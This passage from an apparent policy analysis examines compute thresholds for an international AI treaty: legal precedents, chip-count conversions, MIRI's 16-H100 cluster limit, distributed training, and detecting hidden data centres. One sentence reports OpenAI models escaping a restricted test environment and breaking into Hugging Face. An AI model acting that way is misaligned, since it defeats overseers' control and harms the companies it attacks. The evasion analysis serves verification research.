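Both choices rest on some reasoning about danger. A model larger than any before it may have abilities that nobody predicted, so a government has good reason to want early notice. Models at the frontier may already show warning signs, and a government may want to check a company's assurance that they don't. But this reasoning applies to whichever models are largest at the time. It would have supported a threshold of 10^23 a few years earlier and would support a higher one after a few more years of growth. Heim and Koessler acknowledge high uncertainty about the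 risk from models trained with different amounts of compute, and nothing in the record of either law connects its threshold to an estimate of how much compute a dangerous ability requires.

The wording of the AI Act fits this reading. It compares a model with "the most advanced" ones and gives no date for the comparison. Heim and Koessler infer that the legislators had a moving group of models in mind, and that the Commission should move the threshold along with the frontier. A study for the Commission, by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommends using the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models and advises against trying to track a fixed level of ability with it. (Heim is a co-author of this study as well, so the two works are not independent.)

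A ranking of this kind suits an office that can examine only a limited number of models. It has an odd consequence for a treaty, because the most advanced models make up the top 10 or 20 regardless of whether any of them are dangerous.

### Precedent and coincidence

Of the proposals in the earlier table, Aguirre's has the clearest documented link to one of these laws. *Keep the Future Human* cites Biden's order as an earlier, less detailed version of the reporting Aguirre wants, and calls for a new order to replace it. He takes the idea of compulsory reporting from the order, but his register would begin at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the order's threshold. His cap of 10^27 FLOP doesn't come from the order, which contained no cap.

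Aguirre's reporting level equals the European threshold of 10^25, but his explanation of that level doesn't cite the AI Act. He discusses the Act elsewhere, mostly to criticise it. He had already proposed 10^25 as a ceiling on training in the 2023 version of his essay, published shortly before the EU's final agreement, and supported it there by comparing GPT-4 with the human brain.

Scholefield and colleagues treat the AI Act, the order and SB 1047 as precedents for treaty proposals, and observe that the proposals generally set lower thresholds. Because the laws don't ban anything, their thresholds are comparable only to the proposals' reporting levels. All six reporting levels in the earlier table are below the American 10^26. Three are also below the EU's 10^25, and the other three equal it.

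The thresholds for banning training are more scattered. Four of the six are at or below 10^25, the level at which European law requires only a notification and some safety work. The other two are at 10^27, above every threshold in the national and European laws.

Trager and colleagues published their scheme in August 2023, two months before Biden signed the order, so they cannot have borrowed from it. When a later proposal uses the same number as a law, both may have started from the same model. The EU wanted to include GPT-4 among the models it regulated, PauseAI wanted to catch models likely to exceed it, and Aguirre compared it with the brain. Anyone who rounds GPT-4's estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP to a power of ten will probably write 10^25. The reviews give no reason why *A Narrow Path* and Al Ramiah and colleagues chose this figure, so its origin in those proposals remains open.

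Laws and treaty proposals can use the same number for different purposes, as 10^23 shows. In Biden's order, it was the reporting threshold for biological models. In Bilge's draft treaty, it is the most that anyone outside a joint international laboratory may use. In the Commission's guidelines, it helps decide whether a model counts as general-purpose, which brings only basic duties such as documentation. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the Commission first proposed 10^22 and raised it after a public consultation.

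### Why a reporting threshold makes a poor detection goal

Heim and Koessler think regulators should use a compute threshold as an "initial filter" to choose which models to examine, then decide which safeguards to require based on the results. Training compute is easy to measure, but it is a crude guide to danger. Even if it predicted a model's abilities perfectly, the risk would still depend on who uses the model and how well society can defend itself.

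Other laws also use numerical thresholds to decide where regulators should look first. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess the risks they create, although a platform does not suddenly become dangerous at that size.

A filter can tolerate mistakes because a second stage can correct them. The maker of a harmless model that crosses 10^25 can ask the Commission to release it from the extra duties, and the Commission can designate a worrying model that stays below the threshold. A treaty that bans training above a limit has no such second stage. Inspectors have to establish whether a forbidden run happened, and a run they miss may already have produced the model that the treaty was meant to prevent.

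This difference should affect the choice of threshold. Heim and Koessler argue that, other things being equal, stricter requirements call for higher thresholds, because a crude measure shouldn't impose heavy burdens on many people. Most of the treaty drafts instead apply a far stricter rule at the same threshold or a lower one. MIRI's argument that a limit set too high could end in catastrophe is a reason to depart from Heim and Koessler's principle. But a drafter who does so can't also cite the AI Act in support of the number, because the EU accepted 10^25 on the understanding that crossing it would create some work for a company.

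The laws also depend on companies reporting themselves. Under the AI Act, the developer calculates the training compute and notifies the Commission. A company that wants to sell a model in Europe can hardly keep the model's existence secret, and it risks a fine if it conceals the size. The Commission therefore needs few investigators. The AI Office, which enforces these rules, has about 40 people in its safety unit, according to a New York Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

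A state that secretly trains a forbidden model may never sell it, but use it for its army, its intelligence service or its own AI research. Aguirre points out that the AI Act exempts military AI, and that it restricts the use of dangerous systems in Europe without preventing anyone from building them. The Act also generally exempts testing before a model's release. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and Uuk reports that this exemption left it unclear what the EU could do. A treaty against dangerous training would have to cover the period before release, which the Act largely leaves unregulated.

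Some of the advantages that Heim and Koessler see in training compute weaken for the same reason. They argue that developers can't easily evade a threshold, because training with less compute usually produces a less capable model, which poses less risk. This holds for a company that shrinks its run to stay under the threshold, but a cheating state would keep the run at full size and hide it. Heim and Koessler also note that outsiders such as cloud companies, which rent out computing, can confirm how much a customer used. This outside check is missing when a state owns its data centres.

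Erben and colleagues treat checking declared amounts of computing separately from finding undeclared runs. To check a declared amount, they suggest calculating it in two ways. One multiplies the number of chips by their speed and the time they ran, with an allowance for idle capacity. The other uses the model's number of parameters (the adjustable values that training sets) and the amount of data. If the results disagree, the regulator has a reason to ask why. Both calculations require a declared model, so for undeclared runs they suggest other measures, such as protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large clusters.

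A legal threshold therefore supplies at most one part of a detection goal, the size of the run. It sets no deadline for discovering an unreported run and no probability of doing so. The size may not suit a treaty either. At 40% of peak speed, 10,000 H100s reach 10^25 FLOP in about a month and 10^26 FLOP in about ten months. For a regulator in Brussels, the choice between these thresholds determines how many companies have to file papers. An inspectorate that needs three months to find and enter a suspicious site would catch the 10^26 FLOP run before it finished, but not the 10^25 FLOP run.

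Small errors also matter more in a treaty than in domestic regulation. Heim and Koessler think the exact counting method is unimportant for regulation, because the compute used in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year, so a model just under the threshold would soon have a successor above it. Under a ban, a dispute over a factor of two could decide whether one government accuses another of a violation.

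A treaty that copied the EU's threshold and promised to follow its revisions could also become weaker when it needed to become stricter. If the EU wants its threshold to cover only a small group of leading models, it has to raise the number as more developers pass it, and France and Germany have asked for an increase. But a treaty meant to keep a particular ability out of reach would have to lower its limit as developers learn to achieve that ability with less compute.

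### The case for a familiar number

Negotiators still have good reasons to look at the laws. They need a number, and nobody has derived one from a threat model. A figure that companies and officials already use needs less explaining than a new one, and a government can present it at home as an extension of existing practice. If two delegations would accept anything between 10^24 and 10^26, a precedent at 10^25 may help them agree. The Soviet and American governments found no such compromise between three inspections a year and seven.

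Existing laws have also forced people to decide which compute to count. The total under the AI Act includes compute used for pre-training (the main training run on a large body of data), fine-tuning and producing synthetic data (training material generated by another model). Erben and colleagues have drafted instructions for measuring this total, and companies that comply will keep records that a treaty body could use. A national register of large training runs would give international inspectors a list of declared runs from the first day, so they could spend more of their effort looking for undeclared ones.

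Laws and proposals differ on which computation to count. Biden's order counted both floating-point and integer operations (arithmetic on whole numbers), while the AI Act counts only floating-point operations. Heim and Koessler recommend the broader wording because training might one day rely on other kinds of arithmetic. They also prefer to count only pre-training, partly because developers fine-tune models so often that measuring it each time is impractical. Yet they cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A treaty that counted only pre-training would let developers make those improvements without limit, which is presumably why the MIRI draft caps post-training separately.

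The European number is also not equally familiar to everyone, and any agreement would have to include the United States and China. The United States dropped its federal figure in January 2025, and the American states that have set one chose 10^26. Heim and Koessler mention an early draft of a Chinese AI law that lists training compute among the criteria for "critical AI", which suggests that Chinese negotiators would recognise the approach, even if not the number.

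The legal figures are therefore most useful as reporting levels, which is what legislators chose them for. Parties could require developers to declare every run above 10^25 FLOP, as European law already does, and set the ban and the detection goal on other grounds. The parties should write the number into the agreement, with their own procedure for changing it. Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months, and a treaty that only referred to it would have lost its threshold when a new president took office.

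## Turning a training limit into a cluster size

Once an agreement contains a training limit, inspectors need to know how many chips it takes to break it. The answer comes from a single division:

chips needed = training limit ÷ (operations per second per chip × share of peak speed achieved × seconds allowed)

An H100's exact 16-bit speed is 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second. With the earlier example's 40% of peak speed and thirty days, a limit of 10^24 FLOP works out to about 980 chips. A treaty would normally contain only the training limit, so someone has to assume the chip's speed, the percentage of peak speed and the number of days.

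### Precision, utilisation and patience

A chip's speed depends on how precisely it represents numbers. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and developers have begun to train models at the lower precision. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues counts operations either in the format the developer used or as their 16-bit equivalent, whichever gives the higher total. Each 8-bit operation therefore counts in full, and a developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic on the same chips reaches the limit in about half the time.

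Cluster size needs a separate rule, because a cluster's rated speed would otherwise double when its owner switched from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. The Scher draft defines an H100-equivalent by the H100's 16-bit speed. As an alternative, it uses "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each input, so an H100 scores almost the same at either precision.

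Without such a rule, conversions go wrong. A footnote in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s or about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s. The H100 count fits that chip's 16-bit speed. The B200 count implies 10^16 FLOP/s per chip, more than four times the B200's 16-bit speed, so Aguirre presumably used a lower precision for it. At 16 bits, the same threshold would allow about 440 B200s.

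Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a training run achieves. Chips lose time waiting for data from their own memory or from other chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues, in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), suggest comparing a system's arithmetic speed with its memory speed to see which limits it. Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic. Assuming high utilisation is cautious because a cheater who uses chips efficiently needs fewer of them.

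The time allowed for training has the largest effect and is the hardest to settle. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, written at MIRI, Rahman (2026) estimates it with a formula from Epoch AI. While chips and methods are improving and budgets are growing, a developer who starts a very long run will be overtaken by someone who starts later with the benefit of those gains. The longest run worth starting, in years, is one divided by the sum of the three yearly growth rates.

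Computing per dollar now grows 1.37-fold a year, algorithmic efficiency threefold and spending on the largest runs 3.5-fold. As continuous rates these are 0.31, 1.10 and 1.25, which add up to 2.67. The longest sensible run is the reciprocal, 0.37 years, or about four and a half months. Under the Scher draft, Rahman expects growth to slow to 6%, 50% and 3% a year, which would extend the longest sensible run to 740 days. A treaty that slows AI progress therefore also gives a cheater a reason to train for longer, which requires fewer chips for the same amount of computing.

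The table shows how many H100s it takes to reach two of the proposed training limits.

| Time allowed | 10^24 FLOP, 16-bit, 40% utilisation | 10^24 FLOP, 8-bit, 50% utilisation | 10^27 FLOP, 16-bit, 40% utilisation | 10^27 FLOP, 8-bit, 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 980 | 390 | 980,000 | 390,000 |
| 4.5 months | 210 | 85 | 210,000 | 85,000 |
| 740 days | 40 | 16 | 40,000 | 16,000 |

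Precision and utilisation together change the cluster size by a factor of 2.5, and the length of the training run changes it by a factor of 25. For a limit of 10^24 FLOP, inspectors might have to look for a cluster of 1,000 chips or one of 16, depending mostly on how long they think a cheater would wait. A longer run also gives inspectors and whistleblowers more time to expose it, so Rahman expects some cheaters would prefer to hurry. How many would hurry depends on how good the monitoring is, so the run length used to set the detection goal also depends partly on that goal.

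### Why MIRI chose 16 chips

Under the Scher draft, any set of AI chips with more capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Three standard eight-chip servers in the same building would exceed that limit. Governments would have 120 days to find all such clusters and bring them under monitoring. Smaller sets could stay where they are, as long as nobody combines them or uses them for forbidden training.

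The draft's commentary assumes 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, which gives 16 H100s a speed of about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. They would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring of training runs begins, and two years to reach the training limit of 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues accept that people could reach the lower threshold on undeclared chips, but judge that reaching the higher one would be "somewhat impractical". They think that with the research bans in place, whatever can be trained on 16 chips in a realistic time probably poses little risk.

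But two years is almost exactly the 740 days that Rahman gives as the longest sensible run under the draft, so a single cluster of the permitted size could just reach the training limit while the run was still worth finishing. The two figures aren't independent, because Rahman chose the growth rates after corresponding with the draft's writers. The five years calculated earlier, at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, is well over 740 days. Whether 16 chips are safe therefore depends on how well 8-bit training works for the model in question.

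Scher and colleagues also considered who owns chips. In mid-2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, and very few individuals had that many, so a hobbyist wouldn't break the rule by accident. That will become less true as chips get cheaper. Aguirre cites a study that found the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 30% a year. If the price of computing fell at the same rate, the equivalent of 16 H100s would cost about $84,000 after five years. Prices would presumably fall more slowly under the draft, because it restricts chip production.

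Their remaining reason for choosing 16 chips is that a smaller limit would be even harder to police. They think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 are probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000, think the search may become quite difficult below 100, and expect even 16 to be challenging.

The figure of 16 is therefore a compromise. A smaller number would make the forbidden run slower, while a larger one would affect fewer hobbyists and be easier to police. None of these reasons includes an estimate of what inspectors would find. Scher and colleagues say that the number might have to fall to 8. A cluster that size would need four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but inspectors would have even less chance of finding it.

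They also describe a staged alternative, in which governments might declare every data centre with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days, then those above 10,000 in the next thirty, and so on. The legal threshold would then fall roughly as fast as intelligence agencies improved their ability to check it. But a state would have more time to hide its smaller clusters before it had to declare them.

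A LessWrong reader objected that a limit of 16 H100s is too low. The largest training runs of the time used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the reader calculated that 16 H100s at 16-bit precision and 50% utilisation would need 1,981 years to match one. Since runs of that size hadn't caused a catastrophe, the reader thought it would be enough if a small cluster needed about fifty years to complete one. Allowing for a tenfold improvement in methods, that would permit clusters of 64 H100s.

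A respondent for MIRI said the two sides were using different targets. The draft is meant to keep people below 10^24 FLOP, which is 1/500 of the compute used in the largest runs. The respondent also recommended assuming 8-bit arithmetic, which halves the reader's figure to about a thousand years. On MIRI's assumptions, 64 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in six months.

Both calculations are correct, and the dispute is about the training limit. Someone who thinks that models at the 2025 frontier are safe has no reason to worry about 16 chips or 64. But the reader's allowance for better methods looks small for a period of fifty years. Even at the reduced rate of 50% a year that Rahman assumes under the draft, methods would improve tenfold in less than six years.

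### Speed caps counted in chips

*A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* set thresholds in FLOP/s, which convert directly into chips. A speed of 10^17 FLOP/s takes about 100 H100s, and 10^20 takes about 100,000. The table pairs each speed with the training figure at the same level of the same proposal, and shows how long a cluster of that speed would take to reach that figure at 40% utilisation. The figures for *A Narrow Path* come from Koopmanschap and Barten. For comparison, the table includes the American reporting rule for clusters, which Rahman traces to Biden's executive order and the proposed regulation to implement it.

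| Source | What the threshold triggers | Speed (FLOP/s) | H100-equivalents | Matching training figure (FLOP) | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher draft | Monitoring | 1.6 × 10^16 | 16 | 10^22 (monitored) | 18 days |
| Scher draft | Monitoring | 1.6 × 10^16 | 16 | 10^24 (banned) | 5 years |
| *A Narrow Path* | Licence | 10^17 | 100 | 10^25 | 7.9 years |
| *A Narrow Path* | Ban | 10^19 | 10,000 | 10^27 | 7.9 years |
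| Aguirre | Reporting | 10^18 | 1,000 | 10^25 | 9.5 months |
| Aguirre | Ban | 10^20 | 100,000 | 10^27 | 9.5 months |
| US order (revoked) | Reporting | 10^20 | 100,000 | 10^26 | 29 days |

*A Narrow Path* and Aguirre propose the same training limit, but their speed caps differ by a factor of ten. In *A Narrow Path*, the speed cap is much stricter than the training limit. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would perform about 5 × 10^25 FLOP in four and a half months, a twentieth of the training limit. If the cap applies to training clusters, a developer with one lawful cluster would have no practical way to reach the limit of 10^27 FLOP, so the proposal is less permissive than its training limit makes it look.

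Aguirre evidently chose his numbers to fit together, since *Keep the Future Human* notes that a cluster at the reporting speed would reach the training figure after several months. But the cap of 10^20 FLOP/s applies only to running a model. The *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human* define this rate as the computing that goes into each new output divided by the time since the last one. For a model running steadily, this is roughly the speed of the cluster it runs on. The cap would therefore stop an operator from running a single AI system on more than about 100,000 H100s, but it wouldn't stop a company from owning a million or training on more than 100,000.

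Aguirre's 10^18 FLOP/s is closer to an ordinary limit on clusters. Chips in a high-speed cluster of that size, about 1,000 H100s, would need regular permission to keep working. A remote "governor" would grant permission after receiving data on how the owner was using the chips. Aguirre also wants each chip's hardware to allow connections only to a list of specified chips, which would physically cap the size of a cluster. Existing chips would need at least new software for this, and Aguirre expects robust versions to require later generations of hardware.

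The thresholds for clusters and running systems range from 16 to 100,000 chips, a factor of more than 6,000. A data centre with 100,000 chips is hard to hide, while 16 chips fit in an ordinary room. Governments would therefore face very different monitoring problems depending on which threshold they agreed to.

### When the chips are not in one place

The conversion gives the total number of chips but not their location. A rule for clusters catches those chips only if they have to be together. Until recently they did, because chips that train a model must keep combining their results, and ordinary internet connections were too slow for this. Modern data centres use links of 400 gigabits per second or more.

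Researchers have since found ways to train a model while exchanging far less data. Developers have lawful reasons to want this, such as linking several large data centres when no single local grid can power the whole run. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish distributed training, which uses several clusters, from decentralised training, in which community members contribute hardware. They warn that both could make large runs harder to detect and shut down. They also expect more "compute structuring", in which a developer divides a run so that no part crosses a regulatory threshold. The term comes from finance, where people split up payments to avoid the reports banks must file on large ones.

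Scher and colleagues anticipated this problem by including a bandwidth criterion in their definition of a cluster. Chips count together if they are in the same place, if the connections between their servers exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they are networked to work on the same task. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that this rate is slower than the links between AI servers but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre. Ordinary people would therefore not create a cluster by going online.

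The last part of the definition already forbids distributed training on undeclared chips, but this ban is hard to enforce because an inspector who found one small site might be unable to show that it belonged to a larger operation. Other rules don't cover distributed training over slower connections. Aguirre's permission system covers only clusters with high-speed connections, and the American reporting rule applied only to clusters connected at more than 300 gigabits per second.

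To find out how serious the problem is, Rahman built a simulator from published experiments. It multiplies the denominator of the conversion by an efficiency between zero and one, because spreading a run over many sites wastes some of the computing. The waste generally grows with the number of sites. Even so, simulated runs using only sites too small to require registration under the Scher draft reached the training thresholds of that draft (10^24 FLOP), the AI Act (10^25) and California's SB 53 (10^26). At 10^25 FLOP, a distributed run cost about three times as much as one in a single cluster. At 10^26 FLOP, the hardware cost just under $4 billion, which MIRI calls unappealing but not prohibitive for those with a strong incentive.

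These results are extrapolations, and they are less reliable for larger runs. The largest published run of the main type that Rahman studied used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. MIRI's training limit is about twice that, so distributed training could very likely exceed it. A run of 10^26 FLOP would be about 200 times larger than anything demonstrated, and Rahman acknowledges substantial uncertainty about performance beyond that scale. The simulator also assumes that a cheater has enough good training data and that every site finishes its share of the work on time.

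### Adding memory to the definition

In April 2026, MIRI amended the Scher draft in response to this work. A set of chips now counts as a covered cluster if it exceeds 16 H100s in either computing speed or memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so the new memory threshold is 1,280 gigabytes. According to Rahman, every earlier proposal or law defined a cluster by speed alone.

A site can only train a model that fits in its memory, unless it splits the model with other sites, which is less efficient. Chips differ in how much memory they have relative to their speed, so a rule based on speed lets unregistered clusters of some chips hold much larger models than 16 H100s could. For a chip as fast as an H100 but with 144 gigabytes of memory, the new memory criterion cuts the largest unregistered cluster from 16 chips to 8. Rahman expects the change to affect few other systems, since research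 workstations, standard eight-chip servers and most graphics hardware stay below the threshold.

MIRI announced that the amendment "nearly doubles" what an evader would pay to train a frontier-scale model, and that the evader would need five times as many sites. Rahman's full study, published in May, gives the same figure for sites but estimates that a 10^25 FLOP run would cost only about 50% more. The two cost estimates may refer to runs of different sizes, but neither increase would deter a government that wanted the model badly enough.

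The larger number of sites could help detection more than the extra cost does. Each site needs equipment, a building and technicians, any of whom might report the operation. MIRI's announcement describes a network of tens of thousands of sites, which would be very hard to keep secret. But the full study finds that hundreds or a few thousand sites would be enough for models near the 2025 frontier, and a run only slightly above MIRI's own limit of 10^24 FLOP would need far fewer. The case for relying on whistleblowers is therefore weakest for the smallest violations that the Scher draft forbids.

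Rahman compared the memory criterion with other countermeasures and rated each against private groups and against states. Whistleblower programmes and a register of chips that can verify their locations both score high against private groups. Against states, no measure scores above medium, and whistleblower programmes score low because a foreign authority can't easily reach or protect people inside a government project. Monitoring internet traffic scores poorly against both. Rahman concludes that several measures together, including short-notice inspections and ordinary intelligence work, would make such networks detectable again, but gives no probability of detecting one.

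Tracking chips is particularly useful against distributed training. A distributed run wastes computing, so it needs more chips than a single cluster would, and a cheater has to keep all of them off the register. To cover such runs, a detection goal would therefore have to specify the total number of chips one party could hold in secret, as well as the size of the largest hidden cluster.

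## The smallest hidden data centre that monitoring can find

Before negotiators set the size of hidden cluster that monitoring must catch, they need to know how large one can grow before outsiders notice it. Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, examine ten ways to detect forbidden training runs and data centres, grouped by how much cooperation they need. Five work with little or no access to the suspected country: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. The other five require the country's consent, as data-centre inspections do, or depend on rules about the chips themselves.

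Customs and bank records can show that somebody bought a lot of chips, but seldom where the chips went. An inspector can establish what a building contains, but only after somebody has chosen which building to inspect. Finding a hidden site therefore depends on signs that outsiders can observe, mainly its cooling plant, power draw and shape, and on information from staff and documents. All this evidence gets weaker as the site gets smaller.

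### How the signs fade with size

Three features visible from above together distinguish a large AI data centre from a warehouse or factory, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group finds and measures data centres. The chips produce so much heat that the cooling equipment extends outside the building, usually as rectangular units with fans on top. Backup generators stand in rows along the walls, and a substation connects the site to the grid. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that analysts can recognise most of these features in images with 50-centimetre pixels, but need pixels smaller than 30 centimetres to see the fans on some kinds of chiller. The layout also varies by country. Chinese operators, for example, often enclose the substation in a building.

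A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents has all of these features. It would draw 100 megawatts at Koopmanschap and Barten's rate of about one kilowatt per chip. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) puts the figure nearer 150 megawatts, because the servers and network around the chips also use power. The smaller sizes in the table follow Koopmanschap and Barten.

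| H100-equivalents | Power draw | Cooling visible from outside | What else resembles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–150 MW | Large arrays of cooling units, with a substation and rows of generators | The largest cryptocurrency mines and heavy industry, by power draw |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers beside a fairly small building | Other data centres; by power draw, also smelters, chip factories and paper mills |
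| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or on a pad | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, mid-size offices |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units; everything fits in a 12-metre container | Millions of commercial buildings |

At 10,000 H100-equivalents, a hidden data centre would have unusually large cooling equipment for the size of its building. The computers fit into about 2,000 square metres, less than a third of a football pitch, but give off 10 megawatts of heat. Cooling equipment suited to that load makes economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts and normally serves much bigger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. Because most buildings are small, that 3% still includes many buildings, and an analyst would have to use the size of the towers to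 decide which ones to examine more closely.

At 1,000 H100-equivalents the mismatch disappears, because air-cooled chillers can remove one megawatt of heat and many hotels have them. Drones and aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but they also photograph only the outside of the building, and a government can refuse to let them fly over.

Electricity records can also reveal large data centres more easily than small ones. Most commercial buildings use much more power at some hours than at others, while a data centre's demand stays nearly flat. A constant 10-megawatt load stands out in a utility's records, though cryptocurrency mines and factories that run around the clock have one too. A constant 100-kilowatt load could come from a shop with many refrigerators. The method requires the utility's cooperation, and it fails if the operator generates power on site.

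Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest looking for the same steadiness in infrared images, since the temperature of a busy data centre may hardly change during the day. They rate satellite surveillance as highly feasible within a year, but warn that satellites probably can't tell an AI data centre from one that stores photographs or runs a bank's accounts. A successful search would therefore produce a list of buildings to visit.

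The length of that list depends heavily on the minimum size. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, with 70% confidence, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. They thought their count of large sites was probably too low, because their data lacked many Chinese facilities and many that companies run for their own use. Builders have added a great deal since then.

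If a test wrongly flags 1% of innocent sites, inspectors would get about 13 false alarms from testing 1,325 large data centres and 300 from testing 30,000 sites. Those figures include only buildings already known to be data centres. Testing a million ordinary commercial buildings as well would add 10,000 false alarms.

Small sites also leave fewer traces through people and paperwork, since they employ fewer staff and attract less press attention. Epoch AI learns a lot from air-quality permits, which American operators need for their diesel generators. These permits often include blueprints and the owner's name, but a government building a secret site could keep them secret. Its staff might still talk, so Koopmanschap and Barten expect whistleblowers to matter more once somebody is trying to hide a site.

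### The evidence for 10 megawatts

Koopmanschap and Barten's judgment that satellites reliably find sites above 10 megawatts rests largely on one piece of open research. In 2025, Joshua Clymer built a classifier, a program that decides whether a satellite image shows a data centre. It found every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Clymer's notes describe the smallest as a small university cluster.

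Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many sites above 10 megawatts the classifier found, and the strength of the result depends on that number. If a program finds ten sites out of ten, we can be 95% confident only that its detection probability is above 74%. To show with the same confidence that it exceeds 90%, the program would need to find 29 sites out of 29. The four misses are also weak evidence, because a program that found half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about one time in sixteen.

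The test also doesn't locate the boundary precisely. The classifier missed every site below 10 megawatts, and the largest of these was 3.2 megawatts, so the sample contained no sites between those two sizes. The method could start to fail at 4 megawatts or at 9. Koopmanschap and Barten's argument about cooling towers, which become economic somewhere between 5 and 10 megawatts, gives an independent reason to expect a change in that range, but not an exact threshold.

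They also give no false-alarm rate for the classifier. To use it on a whole country, inspectors would have to know how many farms, factories and warehouses it wrongly flags as data centres.

The larger problem is that any such sample consists mostly of sites nobody tried to hide, because researchers can only test a classifier on images of places already known to be data centres. The result therefore applies to ordinary commercial and academic sites, and doesn't measure the chance of finding a site whose owner has studied the same images and built it to avoid detection. Measuring that would require an exercise in which one team disguises a facility and another looks for it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than open research suggests.

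### What public catalogues can show

Several groups have tried to list the world's AI data centres from public information. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes a dataset of more than 500 systems and estimates that the dataset captures 10% to 20% of those that exist. In November 2025, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* launched Epoch AI's more detailed catalogue, which covered 13 of the largest American sites. At that time, the catalogue covered about 15% of the AI computing that manufacturers had delivered, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Koopmanschap and Barten use this figure.

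That figure is now out of date. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put coverage at 44%, across 86 sites. On 3 December, Epoch AI estimated coverage at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

Coverage rose from 15% to 46% in about a year, which suggests that the low initial figure had more to do with how little time the researchers had spent than with any difficulty in seeing the buildings. Neither figure is the probability of detecting a data centre, because Epoch AI was not trying to find every site. It mostly prioritises the biggest sites and leaves out most of those that opened before 2024.

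The catalogue also covers small sites poorly. Epoch AI's *Data centers* lists 99 sites with a total capacity of 20.4 gigawatts. They average about 200 megawatts each, twenty times the size at which Clymer's classifier began to fail. Epoch AI warns that the catalogue may be missing many data centres below 100 megawatts, which together could hold a significant amount of computing. The Federation of American Scientists limits its study to sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings and have no clear visual signs.

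Epoch AI usually starts its search for a data centre with a tip. After the New York Times reported that Amazon was building in Mississippi, researchers searched satellite images of Madison County until they found freshly cleared land and buildings that matched an Amazon site in Indiana. They found other Amazon and Microsoft data centres by chance while looking for one of Meta's. Relying on tips is sensible on a small budget. Commercial images start at about $15 per square kilometre, according to the Federation of American Scientists, so a single pass over China would cost at least $140 million. A government could afford that and has its own satellites, but it would be looking for a site that no newspaper had mentioned.

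The catalogue does show that outsiders can study a data centre in a country that hasn't invited them. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an analysis of Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, estimating its capacity at 7% of that of the world's largest AI data centre.

Its researchers have also found that cooling equipment, the feature analysts rely on most, doesn't always reveal a site. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Amazon isn't hiding these buildings, and the researchers recognise them by their shape. They expect the design to become less practical as chips draw more power in less space.

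### When somebody tries to hide the site

By all the estimates, detection is harder when an operator actively conceals a site. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to conceal 100,000 H100-equivalents, but cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect well-hidden data centres with strict security to be hard to detect through satellite images and inspections of suspected sites.

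Scher and colleagues at MIRI think 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to find. They are more optimistic than Koopmanschap and Barten, but neither group has data on hidden sites. They may differ partly because the MIRI draft relies on national intelligence agencies, which can recruit informants and intercept messages, while Koopmanschap and Barten derive their figures from public research. Koopmanschap and Barten say the true lower limit depends on what those agencies can do with all their methods combined, which outsiders can hardly estimate.

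Specialised sensors would be of limited use in searching for hidden data centres. Scher and Thiergart note that intelligence services already have methods for detecting underground construction, and seismic sensors can pick up the vibration of pumps and fans. But the sensors have to be near the suspected facility, so Koopmanschap and Barten describe them as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search a country.

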